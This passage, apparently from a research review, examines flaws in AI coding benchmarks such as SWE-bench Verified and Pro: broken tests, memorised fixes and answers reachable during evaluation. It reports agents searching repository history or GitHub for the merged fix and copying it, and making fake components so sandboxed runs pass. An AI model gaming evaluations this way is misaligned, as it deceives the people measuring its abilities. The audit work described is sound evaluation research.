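Even some of the tests they defend are debatable. One Django issue is a request to change how Django passes a password to a database program. The gold patch converts the password to text first, and the new test uses a password that isn't text, such as a number. The test rejected 25 patches that lacked the conversion. Leaving it out may be a real bug, or the test may enforce a requirement that isn't in the issue, a fault OpenAI also found in the original tests.

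Verified's overly strict tests may lower the scores of leading submissions by up to 12 points, and its weak tests may raise them by 11 to 15. These errors partly cancel in an average, but not for each agent. Loosening the strict tests changed the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, and strengthening the weak ones changed the rank of all 30. Small differences near the top of the leaderboard are therefore very weak evidence that one agent is better than another.

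### SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers, had designed it to avoid several of Verified's weaknesses. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, describe 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, divided into three parts:

- The public part has 731 tasks from 11 repositories, and anyone can download it.
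- The held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 other repositories. Scale AI keeps it private so that it can later check whether models have become unusually good at the public tasks.
- The commercial part has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases bought from startups. Scale AI publishes scores on it, but not the code.

The public and held-out repositories have copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes modified versions of the code to share them on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected this to discourage AI companies from training on the code. They also excluded fixes of fewer than ten lines and took at most 100 tasks from each repository, so that no project could dominate as Django does in Verified. The average gold patch changes 107 lines in four files. The tasks cover Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript.

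The task descriptions are also more detailed. People rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the gold patch and the tests. Where the tests use new functions or classes, the description gives their names, which should prevent failures like the one in the pylint task.

At first the benchmark looked hard. In the SWE-agent scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 42.7% of the public tasks and GPT-5 passed 41.8%. On the commercial tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 9.1% and GPT-5 scored 15.7%. Private business code may be harder, or the models may have known the public projects better. We can't tell which from these scores, because the two parts have no repositories in common.

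The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, also adopted the benchmark. It announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its public dashboard of AI progress would track scores on Pro.

The day after OpenAI's recommendation, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, done with help from Claude. The most common problem was weak tests. In one task, people should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both relevant tests supply an email address. In another task, the tests require a wrong answer. They check an "is not one of" condition with the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3. The result should be true, but the test expects false because the project had a bug when Scale AI copied its tests. A commenter later reported auditing the whole public set and finding 15% to 24% of the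 tasks unsolvable. The commenter had raised this with the benchmark's maintainers and received no answer.

### OpenAI withdraws its recommendation

The best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The starting figure is probably too low, because Deng and colleagues measured about 42% for both Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, which were available when the benchmark appeared. Even from 42%, the rise was steep enough for OpenAI to audit the benchmark, as it had audited Verified.

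This time an automated filter screened all 731 tasks using their descriptions, their tests and models' attempts to solve them. It marked 286 tasks as suspicious, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents that could access the code and run tests investigated each task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken ones, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30%. It withdrew its recommendation, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026.

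The reviewers sorted the flaws into over-strict tests, descriptions that leave out requirements, misleading descriptions and weak tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* includes a misleading description from OpenLibrary, an online library catalogue. The description specifies a single space where the hidden test requires two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails.

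The two reviews disagree mostly about weak tests, which were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers and 4.1% according to the agent review. Without those tasks, the totals are 24.7% and 23.3%. A correct solution is likely to fail on the remaining flagged tasks, and if all of them were impossible, the highest possible score would be about 75% to 77%. The best model had already reached 80.3%, so, as with Verified, some of its passes must have depended on details that the description got wrong or left out.

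OpenAI had a stake in the result. According to The Decoder, its GPT-5.5 model scored 31 points on Pro in one index of coding agents and 64 to 84 on the other tests. But others found similar problems. Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges flagged 35% of the public tasks as over-strict, although the judges' error rate on Pro is unknown. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports a May 2026 check by Datacurve, which has a competing benchmark. Datacurve collected attempts at 30 random Pro tasks from ten model set-ups and had an AI model judge the patches. Judged against that model's verdicts, Pro's grader rejected 24% of correct patches and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones.

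### Scale AI's repairs

In October 2026, Scale AI and Reflection AI released a corrected version of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, 23 engineers spent 404 hours checking the problems that two AI-assisted audits had flagged, and a final review then covered the whole set. The team repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and dropped 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Dropped |
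|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description never states | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Description gives away the solution or details of the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests are too weak | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grader or the environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 480 affected tasks make up 66% of the public part, more than twice OpenAI's estimate. However, about half of them had faults in the grader or the environment, and many of the repairs for these faults only limited which tests the grader runs. The first four rows of the table total 212 tasks, or 29%, very close to OpenAI's estimate.

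Some of the grader faults changed results. If an agent edited a data file that the hidden tests also change, the old grader could not install the tests and failed the submission, even when the agent's edit was correct. This happened in 44 runs of two models.

The engineers corrected task descriptions but never rewrote tests to match them. If the fault was in the tests, they generally dropped the task. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch, had to solve the task from the corrected description before it could be released.

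These repairs give the clearest evidence that flawed descriptions had been causing failures. In one task, an agent must list the applications on a Mac, including one called Sample.app whose details can't be read. Agents reported "Sample.app", but the test requires "Sample". No agent had passed before the repair. After the engineers added a sentence about removing the ".app" ending, all five systems they tried passed.

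Claude Opus 5 passes 99.4% of the corrected tasks, all but four, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested passes 87.2%. The increase from 80.3% does not measure progress, because the tasks, models and test conditions all changed. The corrections also made the tasks easier, not just fairer, because the descriptions now supply details that an agent previously had to work out.

To separate the strongest systems, Scale AI also selected a Hard subset of 51 tasks that at least two of five model families had failed. Scores on it range from 52.9% to 98.0%. But with so few tasks, the 95% interval around a score of 90% extends about 8 points either way, and the subset does not separate the top four systems.

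### What replaced Pro

OpenAI did not name a new replacement but called for benchmarks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models. One such benchmark, Datacurve's DeepSWE, was already in use. In June 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. With this change, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scaffold rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which had 73.

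Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 tasks in 91 repositories and five programming languages. The tasks were written from scratch instead of collected from old issues, and each has a handwritten grader that checks how the program behaves without requiring a particular implementation. In Datacurve's own comparison, DeepSWE's graders rejected 1.1% of correct patches and accepted 0.3% of wrong ones.

Even so, *TestJack* (2026), a tool for auditing coding benchmarks, found that 29 of the 113 tasks have unclear descriptions. The paper counts a description as unclear if it leaves out a requirement that most of the models with passing runs also ignored. In one such task, the description allows two readings of how a log window should behave at the start, but the official tests check only a setting where both readings give the same result, so an agent can pass with either. This may explain why the graders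 reject so few correct patches even though about a quarter of the descriptions are unclear.

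## Whether models have memorised SWE-bench

Some models pass SWE-bench tasks whose tests require details missing from the task description, which they could do by having memorised the original fix. The fixes may be in their training data, since SWE-bench's issues, fixes and tests are all public and the benchmark has been online since 2023. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) cites a search of the training data of StarCoder, an open model, that found 10.6% of the Verified tasks. Outsiders cannot search the training data of most leading models, so researchers look for signs of memorisation in the models' behaviour.

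### What would count as evidence

They have done this in four ways:

- They ask a model for parts of a task that nobody has shown it, such as the gold patch.
- They give it SWE-bench tasks and similar tasks from elsewhere, with too little information to solve either, and check whether it does better on SWE-bench.
- They test it on issues that people wrote after its training ended.
- They disguise the code in SWE-bench, so that remembering the original is less useful.

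If a model recites text that it could not have guessed, it almost certainly saw that text in training. Comparing a model's scores on two sets of tasks is a less direct test of memorisation, because any other difference between the sets can also produce a gap in scores. But a good comparison could show how much memorisation raises a score, which recitation alone can't show.

### OpenAI's probe

As part of its February 2026 review, OpenAI tried to get models to recite Verified tasks. For each task, it gave GPT-5 the ID, description, gold patch and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 adapted its approach over up to 15 turns, and could change its questions, the general instructions and the opening words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new task-specific information had appeared. In the strongest cases,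 another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI manually reviewed the examples it published.

All three models reproduced material from some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of a Django task, but it described the problem (usernames could end with a line break) and wrote out the patch with the correct line numbers. GPT-5.2 received an ID and part of a sentence about not querying the database when the username is missing, and it produced the line that the developer had added. That line also checks for a missing password, which the hint did not mention.

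The Claude example is weaker evidence of memorisation. Asked about a fix in the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and method, and quoted the four lines of code that the fix deletes. Those lines were in Astropy's public code before the fix, so quoting them shows that the model has memorised some of Astropy's code, but not necessarily the fix. An agent working on the task could also read those lines directly from the code.

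OpenAI had first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one task require a new Django parameter, edit_only, that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added edit_only around version 4.1 or 4.2, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes. A model could have learned about edit_only without training on SWE-bench, and a programmer who had used a later version of Django could also know about it.

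When OpenAI ran the same probe on SWE-bench Pro, it found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

### Why recall does not measure inflation

OpenAI published examples but no count of how many tasks each model could recall. Even a count would not show how far memory inflates the score. That depends on what the model could have done without it:

inflation = m × (p₁ − p₀)

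Here m is the share of tasks the model remembers, p₁ is its pass rate on those tasks, and p₀ is the pass rate it would have had on them without the memory. Suppose a model remembers 30% of the tasks. Memory adds at most 3 points to its score if it could have solved 90% of those tasks anyway, but could add up to 30 points if it could have solved none of them. Probes like OpenAI's help estimate m, but we can't directly observe p₀ in a model that already has the memory.

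The 31 nearly impossible tasks make up 6.2% of Verified. If GPT-5.2 passed all of them from memory, memorisation added 6.2 points to its score, but it may have guessed or worked out some of the missing details.

Remembering a fix doesn't guarantee a pass. In a pilot reported in *SaltBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 solved 13 of 15 Verified tasks. On the two it failed, it wrote lines of the original fix before opening anything that contained them, then ran out of its 40 permitted actions. *SaltBench* describes the contamination as "present and unquantifiable".

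In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to count how many tasks models recall. Human experts split each Verified issue into pieces and revealed them to a model one at a time, from vague to specific. After each piece, they checked whether the model had produced any task-specific details that were not yet in the prompt. Every model tested did so on more than 65% of tasks. That figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model might infer from half an issue. On more than 18% of tasks, the models reproduced code from the patch or details of the tests, which are much harder to infer.

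### Finding the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models a project's name and the text of an issue, and asked which file needed to change. The models could not see the code or a list of files. OpenAI's o3 named a correct file for 76% of Verified tasks.

This could reflect general knowledge of popular projects, or clues in the issue. About 27% of the issues mention the right path. When Liang and colleagues removed issues that contain file paths or import statements, o3 still scored 70%. They also ran the test on other sets of tasks. Averaging their charted results over the ten models gives these scores:

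| Tasks | Average accuracy | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 76% |
| SWE-bench tasks outside Verified | 64% | 69% |
| Mostly newer issues from SWE-bench's projects | 50% | 59% |
| Issues from seven other popular Python projects | 50% | 55% |

Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised specific tasks and are also biased towards SWE-bench's projects. The averages support the first conclusion better than the second. The models did much better on SWE-bench's own tasks than on the other tasks tested, but on newer issues they did no better in SWE-bench's projects than in other popular ones such as NumPy and PyTorch.

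In one of two further tests for remembered code, the researchers deleted the function that the gold patch changes and asked models to rewrite it from its name, the issue and the rest of the file. They measured what share of the five-token sequences in the answer matched the developer's version. (A token is a word or a fragment of code.) Claude 4 Opus reached 34.9% on Verified and 18.2% on the newer issues. But most of the function usually exists before the fix, so a match may again show memory of the project rather than of the fix. When the researchers compared the answers with both the buggy and fixed versions, the overlap differed by only a few percentage points.

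In the other test, models saw only the code just before an edit and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one edited block exactly in 11.7% to 31.6% of Verified tasks, with Claude 4 Opus highest. Some of these blocks may be short enough to guess, and without a comparison with newer tasks, it is unclear how often models guessed them.

Prathifkumar and colleagues ran a similar file-finding test on two Claude models. They compared Verified with BeetleBox, a set of bug reports from which they took five other Python projects, and with SWE-rebench, which collects recent GitHub issues. They scored each answer in two ways, by whether it included every file in the fix and by whether it included at least one. These are the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

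| Tasks | Issue only: all files | Issue only: at least one | With file list: all files | With file list: at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified (500) | 65% | 73% | 76% | 84% |
| BeetleBox (500) | 12% | 43% | 21% | 69% |
| SWE-rebench, January 2025 (109) | 17% | 35% | 43% | 87% |
| SWE-rebench, September 2025 (50) | 12% | 34% | 28% | 74% |

The largest gap, 65% against 12%, probably exaggerates the role of memory. On Verified, when the model found one file it usually found them all, as expected if most fixes edit a single file. On BeetleBox it usually missed others, which suggests that fixes there involve more files and are harder to locate in full.

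Requiring only one correct file removes that handicap, and Verified still leads by at least 30 points when the model sees only the issue. When the model also sees a list of files, the lead over the January tasks disappears. Much of the advantage therefore seems to come from knowing the file names. A real agent can list the files with one command, so remembering their names may save it time without helping it pass many more tasks.

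### The matched-control study

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) object that such comparisons don't separate the effect of memorisation from the effects of other differences. The projects, the length of the issues and the size of the fixes can also affect how easy a file is to find. Verified also consists of issues that reviewers had judged clear. Liang and colleagues gave no uncertainty interval for their gap.

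To control for this, Yang and colleagues took 200 Verified tasks and matched 199 of them, each to a merged bug fix from the same project but not in SWE-bench. The two fixes had to be within a year of each other, differ by at most one in the number of files changed and have issues of similar length. Yang and colleagues chose the pairs before looking at any model's answers.

In nearly half the pairs, at least one issue named a file that the fix changes. The researchers dropped those pairs, plus one pair in which both fixes addressed the same problem. That left 100 pairs from ten projects. Two models then had three guesses at the right file for each issue.

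| Model | Verified tasks | Matched tasks | Gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | 10 points | −3 to 23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | 7 points | −7 to 21 |

Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain the gaps. GPT-4.1 had a gap of 16 points, with an interval of 2 to 30, on the first guess alone, which is closer to what Liang and colleagues measured. But the interval included zero here too when the researchers gave each project equal weight.

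This is a serious objection to treating the earlier gaps as proof of memorisation. With comparable tasks, the evidence that Verified is special becomes inconclusive. Memorisation could still have a large effect, though, because the interval reaches 23 points. The matched fixes are also public and predate GPT-4.1's training cutoff, so the model may have memorised both fixes in a pair. The comparison can detect extra exposure to the benchmark, but not memory of a project's whole history.

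The clarity of Verified's issues may also contribute to the gap. But clarity is unlikely to explain all of the drop that Liang and colleagues saw, because their models did nearly as well on SWE-bench tasks outside Verified.

Yang and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the code-reproduction test, which looked for exact matches to distinctive lines of the patch. Their scoring program flagged 3 of 168 answers. It flagged one of five answers that human reviewers agreed were reproductions. They concluded that the program was too unreliable to show whether reproduction is common or rare.

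The same paper reviews nine set-ups on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each consisting of a benchmark and the scaffolds used with it. The researchers assessed each set-up for three channels through which answers could leak: training data, retrieval during evaluation, and the scaffold, which might put answers or hidden test information into a prompt. They did not rate the channel closed in any of the 27 assessments. A closed rating required complete evidence that no leak was possible, so this result mostly shows how hard it is to rule leaks out.

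They confirmed leaks in four set-ups, all through the scaffold: AssistantBench, SciCode, TAU-bench Airline and, in an older version, the programming benchmark USACO. They confirmed none for SWE-bench Verified Mini, where they rated training exposure as partly open, retrieval as open and scaffold leakage as unknown.

### Issues newer than the models

A model can't have memorised an issue written after its training ended. For *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) built a system that keeps producing tasks from recent issues. It collects and filters pull requests much as SWE-bench did, but uses a language model to work out how to install each project. The team runs each model five times in the same simple scaffold and flags any leaderboard result that includes issues older than the model's release.

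DeepSeek-V3-0324, the March 2025 version of the open model DeepSeek-V3, scored 39.7% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% on SWE-rebench tasks from March and April 2025. All seven open models in the comparison did worse on the recent tasks. Comparing the two versions of DeepSeek-V3 is more informative, because harder tasks would lower both scores without necessarily removing the newer version's lead. The March version beat the December 2024 version by 4.5 points on Verified but scored 0.6 points lower on the recent tasks, though scores vary enough between runs to hide a small improvement.

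*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger drop on SWE-bench-Live, a similar benchmark from Microsoft. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, based on issues written since January 2024. With the same settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the OpenHands scaffold scored 43.2% on Verified and 19.25% on the new tasks.

But the new tasks are also harder. The average fix in SWE-bench-Live changes 103 lines in 3.3 files, compared with about 14 lines in Verified. The agent solved 48% of tasks whose fix changed fewer than five lines in one file, more than its average on Verified. It solved under 10% of tasks whose fix edited at least three files or more than 100 lines. Badertdinov and colleagues also warn that, because SWE-rebench tasks are collected automatically, some may be unclear or impossible to solve from the issue, which lowers scores regardless of memorisation.

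In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the agent solved 23.0% of the tasks from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.9% of the rest. Chance could explain that difference, and both figures are far below 43.2%, so familiarity with a project can't explain most of the drop.

The pass rate also showed no clear trend between early 2024 and early 2025. Prathifkumar and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training cutoff at November 2024, so a strong memory effect should have lowered its pass rate on later issues. The rate dipped in the last quarter of 2024 but recovered in early 2025, which suggests that merely having an issue in the training data gives little advantage. SWE-bench's tasks may still be an exception, because people have copied and discussed them so widely.

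More recent scores are much higher. On 57 tasks from February 2026, SWE-rebench (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.6 first with 65.3%, followed by GPT-5.2 with 64.4%. MiniMax M2.5 scored 54.6% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.5%. Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash finished within one task of one another on that month's bash-only Verified leaderboard.

Memorising SWE-bench, or training on very similar tasks, may have helped the two weaker models catch up on Verified. Alternatively, the recent tasks may be hard enough to separate models that score similarly on easier ones. The sample of 57 tasks is also small, and Opus 4.6's lead over MiniMax M2.5 amounts to about six of them.

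Scores from different months are not comparable either. The open model Kimi K2.5 scored 37.9% on the January tasks and 58.5% on the February ones. Between the two, the SWE-rebench team removed a limit of 80 steps, dropped the worked examples from the prompt and began supplying the names of functions that some tests call. The lack of such names had also made some Verified tasks unfair, so earlier scores on recent issues were probably too low for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

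A benchmark of recent issues also needs regular updates, because newer models may have trained on its older issues. Microsoft's *SWE-bench-Live* adds 50 issues a month to its main test set, according to its project page, and keeps two smaller sets fixed so that scores on them stay comparable. As the fixed sets age, new models are more likely to have trained on them. In December 2025, Microsoft warned that Claude 4.5 might have seen the answers, because its training data extended to July 2025.

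### Disguising the code

Chen and colleagues came closest to measuring how much memorisation affects the score. They kept the Verified tasks but changed how the code looked to the agent. They reworded the issue, renamed the project's files, classes and functions (Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite), reordered the code in the files that the fix changes, and rewrote the code near the bug without changing what it does. A translation program converted the new names back whenever the agent ran a command, so the original tests still worked.

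| Model | Original | Disguised | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The Gemini result comes from only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of memorisation, so Gemini's drop on all 500 would probably be smaller.

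Renaming caused most of the drop, lowering the other three models' scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points by itself. Of these three, only DeepSeek scored lower when the issue was reworded, by 2.0 points. The agents also had to search much more. In one Django task, an agent needed 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch.

The new names could make any task harder, even for a model with no memory of the project, because a class name like LedgerSuite gives a poor idea of what the class does. To check this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model passed 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise, which suggests that the new names alone don't make tasks harder. But on Verified, the disguise removed about a quarter of the same model's passes. A similar effect on the newer tasks would have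 removed only four or five, and chance could mask a drop that small.

Even if the disguise adds no difficulty of its own, the drop of 6 to 14 points may overstate or understate how much memorised fixes raise scores. The drop includes the loss of ordinary knowledge about Django and the other projects, which experienced developers also use and which helps with real work on those projects. But it may miss cases where a model matches the disguised bug to the original and reproduces the developer's fix from memory.

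## Answers reachable from inside the test environment

An agent that has not memorised a fix may still be able to look it up during the test. The fix is on the web, and it may also be in the agent's copy of the project.

### What a SWE-bench container holds

Each SWE-bench task runs in its own container. Epoch AI, which rebuilt the containers in 2025 to make them smaller, describes each one as having three layers. The bottom layer is a basic Linux system, and the middle one adds the Python version and libraries the project needs. To build the top layer, a script downloads the project's repository from GitHub, resets the files to the commit just before the fix, and removes the link to GitHub.

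Restoring the files to an earlier state does not necessarily remove later commits from the repository's history. In the Django container that Epoch AI examined, stored history took up 291 of the top layer's 330 megabytes. Much of that history is legitimate help, because a human developer would also consult past commits to see why the code looks as it does. But the script downloads the repository long after the bug's discovery, so the history can also include the fix.

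Epoch AI warned that an agent might reach those later commits, but considered this unlikely with the models of the time. According to NIST, the US standards agency, users of SWE-bench Verified caught agents searching the history for information about the project's future later in 2025. The maintainers then removed later history from the containers and did further cleaning in early 2026, according to Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a 2026 article from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding tools.

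The leak seems to have had little effect on the scores of most 2025 models. Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used AI reviewers to search old transcripts for cheating and checked the successful cases by hand. The transcripts covered five models with internet access on 498 Verified tasks. OpenAI's o3 passed two tasks after reading a newer version of the project's code, and the other four models passed none that way, for a total of 2 in 2,490 runs (about 0.1%). CAISI also found that Claude Opus 4 opened some later commits in the repository history, but never the fix for its task. The reviewers may have missed cases, so these counts are minimums.

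More recent agents look up fixes far more often, as Liu and Han found with DeepSeek and Qwen models. Training may be one reason. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour passes the tests, which can include copying the fix if the containers expose it. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-32B, trained in unrepaired containers, tried to search the history more often as training went on. The researchers counted commands that suggested such searches, but did not measure how often the model succeeded in copying a fix.

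The maintainers' repair also doesn't fix copies downloaded earlier, such as Cursor's. *Maco-RL* (2026), a November paper on training agents, reports that a model was still retrieving fixes from the history in Verified runs. The researchers removed the history, along with installed copies of the projects, which can also contain the finished code.

Agents with web access can still find answers online after the Git history is removed. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of OpenSWE, a set of similar training tasks, after researchers had cleaned its history. In 24 of 66 sessions, the agent fetched the repository or the fix from GitHub.

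### Cursor's experiment

Jain measured the combined effect of both routes on SWE-bench Pro. He first had an AI auditor read 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 on its highest effort setting, Max, and judge whether the agent had retrieved the known answer. The auditor saw the task description and everything the agent did, but not whether the run passed.

In 57% of the runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and reproduced the fix almost word for word. In 9%, it took the fix from the repository history. The agent had retrieved the fix in 63% of the runs that passed.

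Agents can also work out from the environment that a fix must exist. In a task from SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, an agent tried to reproduce a 2019 bug in the data-processing program jq. The attempt failed because the container included a newer copy of jq without the bug. The agent concluded that someone had already solved the problem and began looking for the solution.

Jain then reran both benchmarks in a sealed environment. The environment replaced the project's history with a single commit until grading and blocked internet access except to approved sites that supply software packages.

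| Benchmark | Agent | Open | Sealed | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 points |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 points |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 Max | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 points |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.1% | 79.3% | 3.8 points |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.1% | 71.6% | 7.5 points |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 points |
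| Multilingual | Opus 4.6 Max | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 points |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, beat Opus 4.6 on Multilingual by almost 3 points in the open environment but lost to it by more than 4 in the sealed one. Opus 4.8 Max's apparent improvement over Opus 4.6 shrank from 15 points to 6 when the environment was sealed. The GPT models' drops of 1 to 4 points are harder to interpret, because one agent's score can vary by that much between runs in the same environment.

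### Why a 63% retrieval rate cost only 14 points

If Opus 4.8 Max retrieved the fix in 63% of its successful runs, then 54.9 of its 87.1 points on SWE-bench Pro (0.63 × 87.1) came from runs that used retrieval, and the other 32.2 came from runs that didn't. But sealing the environment lowered the score by only 14.1 points.

Suppose the sealed agent again passed every task it had passed without retrieval, and again failed every task it had failed. Then 73.0 − 32.2 = 40.8 points of its sealed score came from tasks where it had earlier retrieved the fix. The agent could therefore pass 40.8 / 54.9, or 74%, of those tasks without looking anything up.

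Neither assumption is exactly right, because reruns always reverse some verdicts, but the conclusion doesn't depend on them much. Even if the sealed agent had passed every task it had failed before, worth 12.9 points, it would still have needed to pass 51% of the tasks with retrieved fixes to reach 73.0%.

The auditor's accuracy is a bigger source of uncertainty, and Jain gives no error rate for the auditor. If the true share of successes with retrieval were 50% instead of 63%, the estimate of three quarters would fall to about two thirds.

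An agent that passes in the sealed environment may also have remembered the fix from training instead of working it out. Part of the drop in score may come from bad tasks rather than the agent's ability, because a retrieved fix can supply details that the hidden tests require and the description omits. In the open environment, Opus 4.8 Max scored well above the ceiling of about 75% to 77% that OpenAI's audit implied for SWE-bench Pro, and in the sealed one it scored just below.

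Sealing also removed resources that a working programmer would use, including online documentation and the project's past commits. The drop therefore reflects the loss of both retrieved fixes and legitimate help. Losing the legitimate help probably mattered little, since Opus 4.6 worked under the same restrictions and lost less than a point on either benchmark. In the runs behind CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, agents used the internet mostly to install packages, which Cursor still allowed, and consulted documentation particularly on cybersecurity tasks. But Opus 4.8 may rely on documentation more than Opus 4.6 does, and Jain did not test the two losses separately.

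The network control, which Jain describes as a best effort, may also have been imperfect. Package repositories can hold newer versions of the project the agent is repairing, and o3 had found fixes that way in CAISI's runs.

Cursor has a commercial interest in these results because it sells a model, Composer 2.5, that competes with the others in the table, and the article recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as its own CursorBench. Still, Composer 2.5 had the largest drop of any model on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain no longer treats its open score there as reliable.

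### Other estimates for SWE-bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* reports a similar result from before Scale AI's team closed the network. An unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or 68%. The 114 lost passes equal 15.6 percentage points on 731 tasks. Both figures are close to those for Opus 4.8 Max in Cursor's experiment.

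The same paper summarises *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), in which Zheng, Shang and colleagues blocked a list of code-hosting sites, hid files left over from testing and refined 102 of the benchmark's tasks. With the leaks blocked, 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. Two runs under identical conditions should produce about as many changes in each direction, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. If the comparison covered all 731 public tasks, the net loss of 171 passes is about 23 percentage points, more than either model lost in Cursor's experiment.

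| Source | Model | Passes with retrieved fixes | Effect of closing the routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain | Opus 4.8 Max | 63% of passes | −14.1 points |
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | Not given | −20.7 points |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Unnamed frontier model | 351 | 114 of the 351 lost (15.6 points) |
| *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* | One model | Not given | Net loss of 171 passes (about 23 points if all 731 tasks ran) |

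The studies agree that retrieval can add 14 points or more, but there is no standard amount to subtract from a score measured with the network open. When Scale AI's team ran Claude Opus 5 with the network open on its 642 corrected tasks, the agent contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of runs. The model, task descriptions and containers all differed from Cursor's, so it's unclear which of them made lookups rarer. Jain also saw more attempts to find the answer when the prompt told the agent to keep working without stopping.

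Retrieval can distort a comparison by widening or hiding the gap between models. In Cursor's runs, it widened the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6. In *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, Luo and Peng (2026) found that it hid one. They gave models questions based on Wikipedia, either with the intended material alone or with an extra source that contained the answer. A larger Qwen model led a smaller one by 5 points with the intended material, but the lead vanished when both could see the answer. When the extra source was replaced with a matched one containing a wrong answer, success rates were 19 to 26 points lower. So the models were relying on what the source contained, rather than benefiting from having more to read.

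With the network closed, some agents that could not download a software component made a fake one outside the project's code. Scale AI's team found Gemini 3.8 Flash, Opus 5 and the open model Inkling doing this. Their submissions passed in the sandbox where the agent had worked but failed in a fresh container, because the fake component was not part of the patch. The team now applies each patch to a clean copy of the project before grading it. This doesn't catch a fake component inside the patch, so the team also inspects patches for them.

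### Memory, time limits and crashes

Computing resources affect scores less than open access to fixes does, but enough to change the ranking of close competitors. In Anthropic's Terminal-Bench experiment, scores differed by 6 points between strict and unlimited resources, and the intermediate settings show where that difference came from.

Under strict resource limits, 5.8% of tasks failed because of the infrastructure, often because the system killed the container when memory use briefly rose. Allowing three times the recommended resources made the test more reliable by reducing that share to 2.1%. The pass rate did not change measurably, because most of the affected runs would have failed anyway. Removing the limits altogether cut infrastructure failures by only another 1.6 points, but it also made the test easier. The pass rate rose by almost 4 points because agents could now use methods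 that needed more memory.

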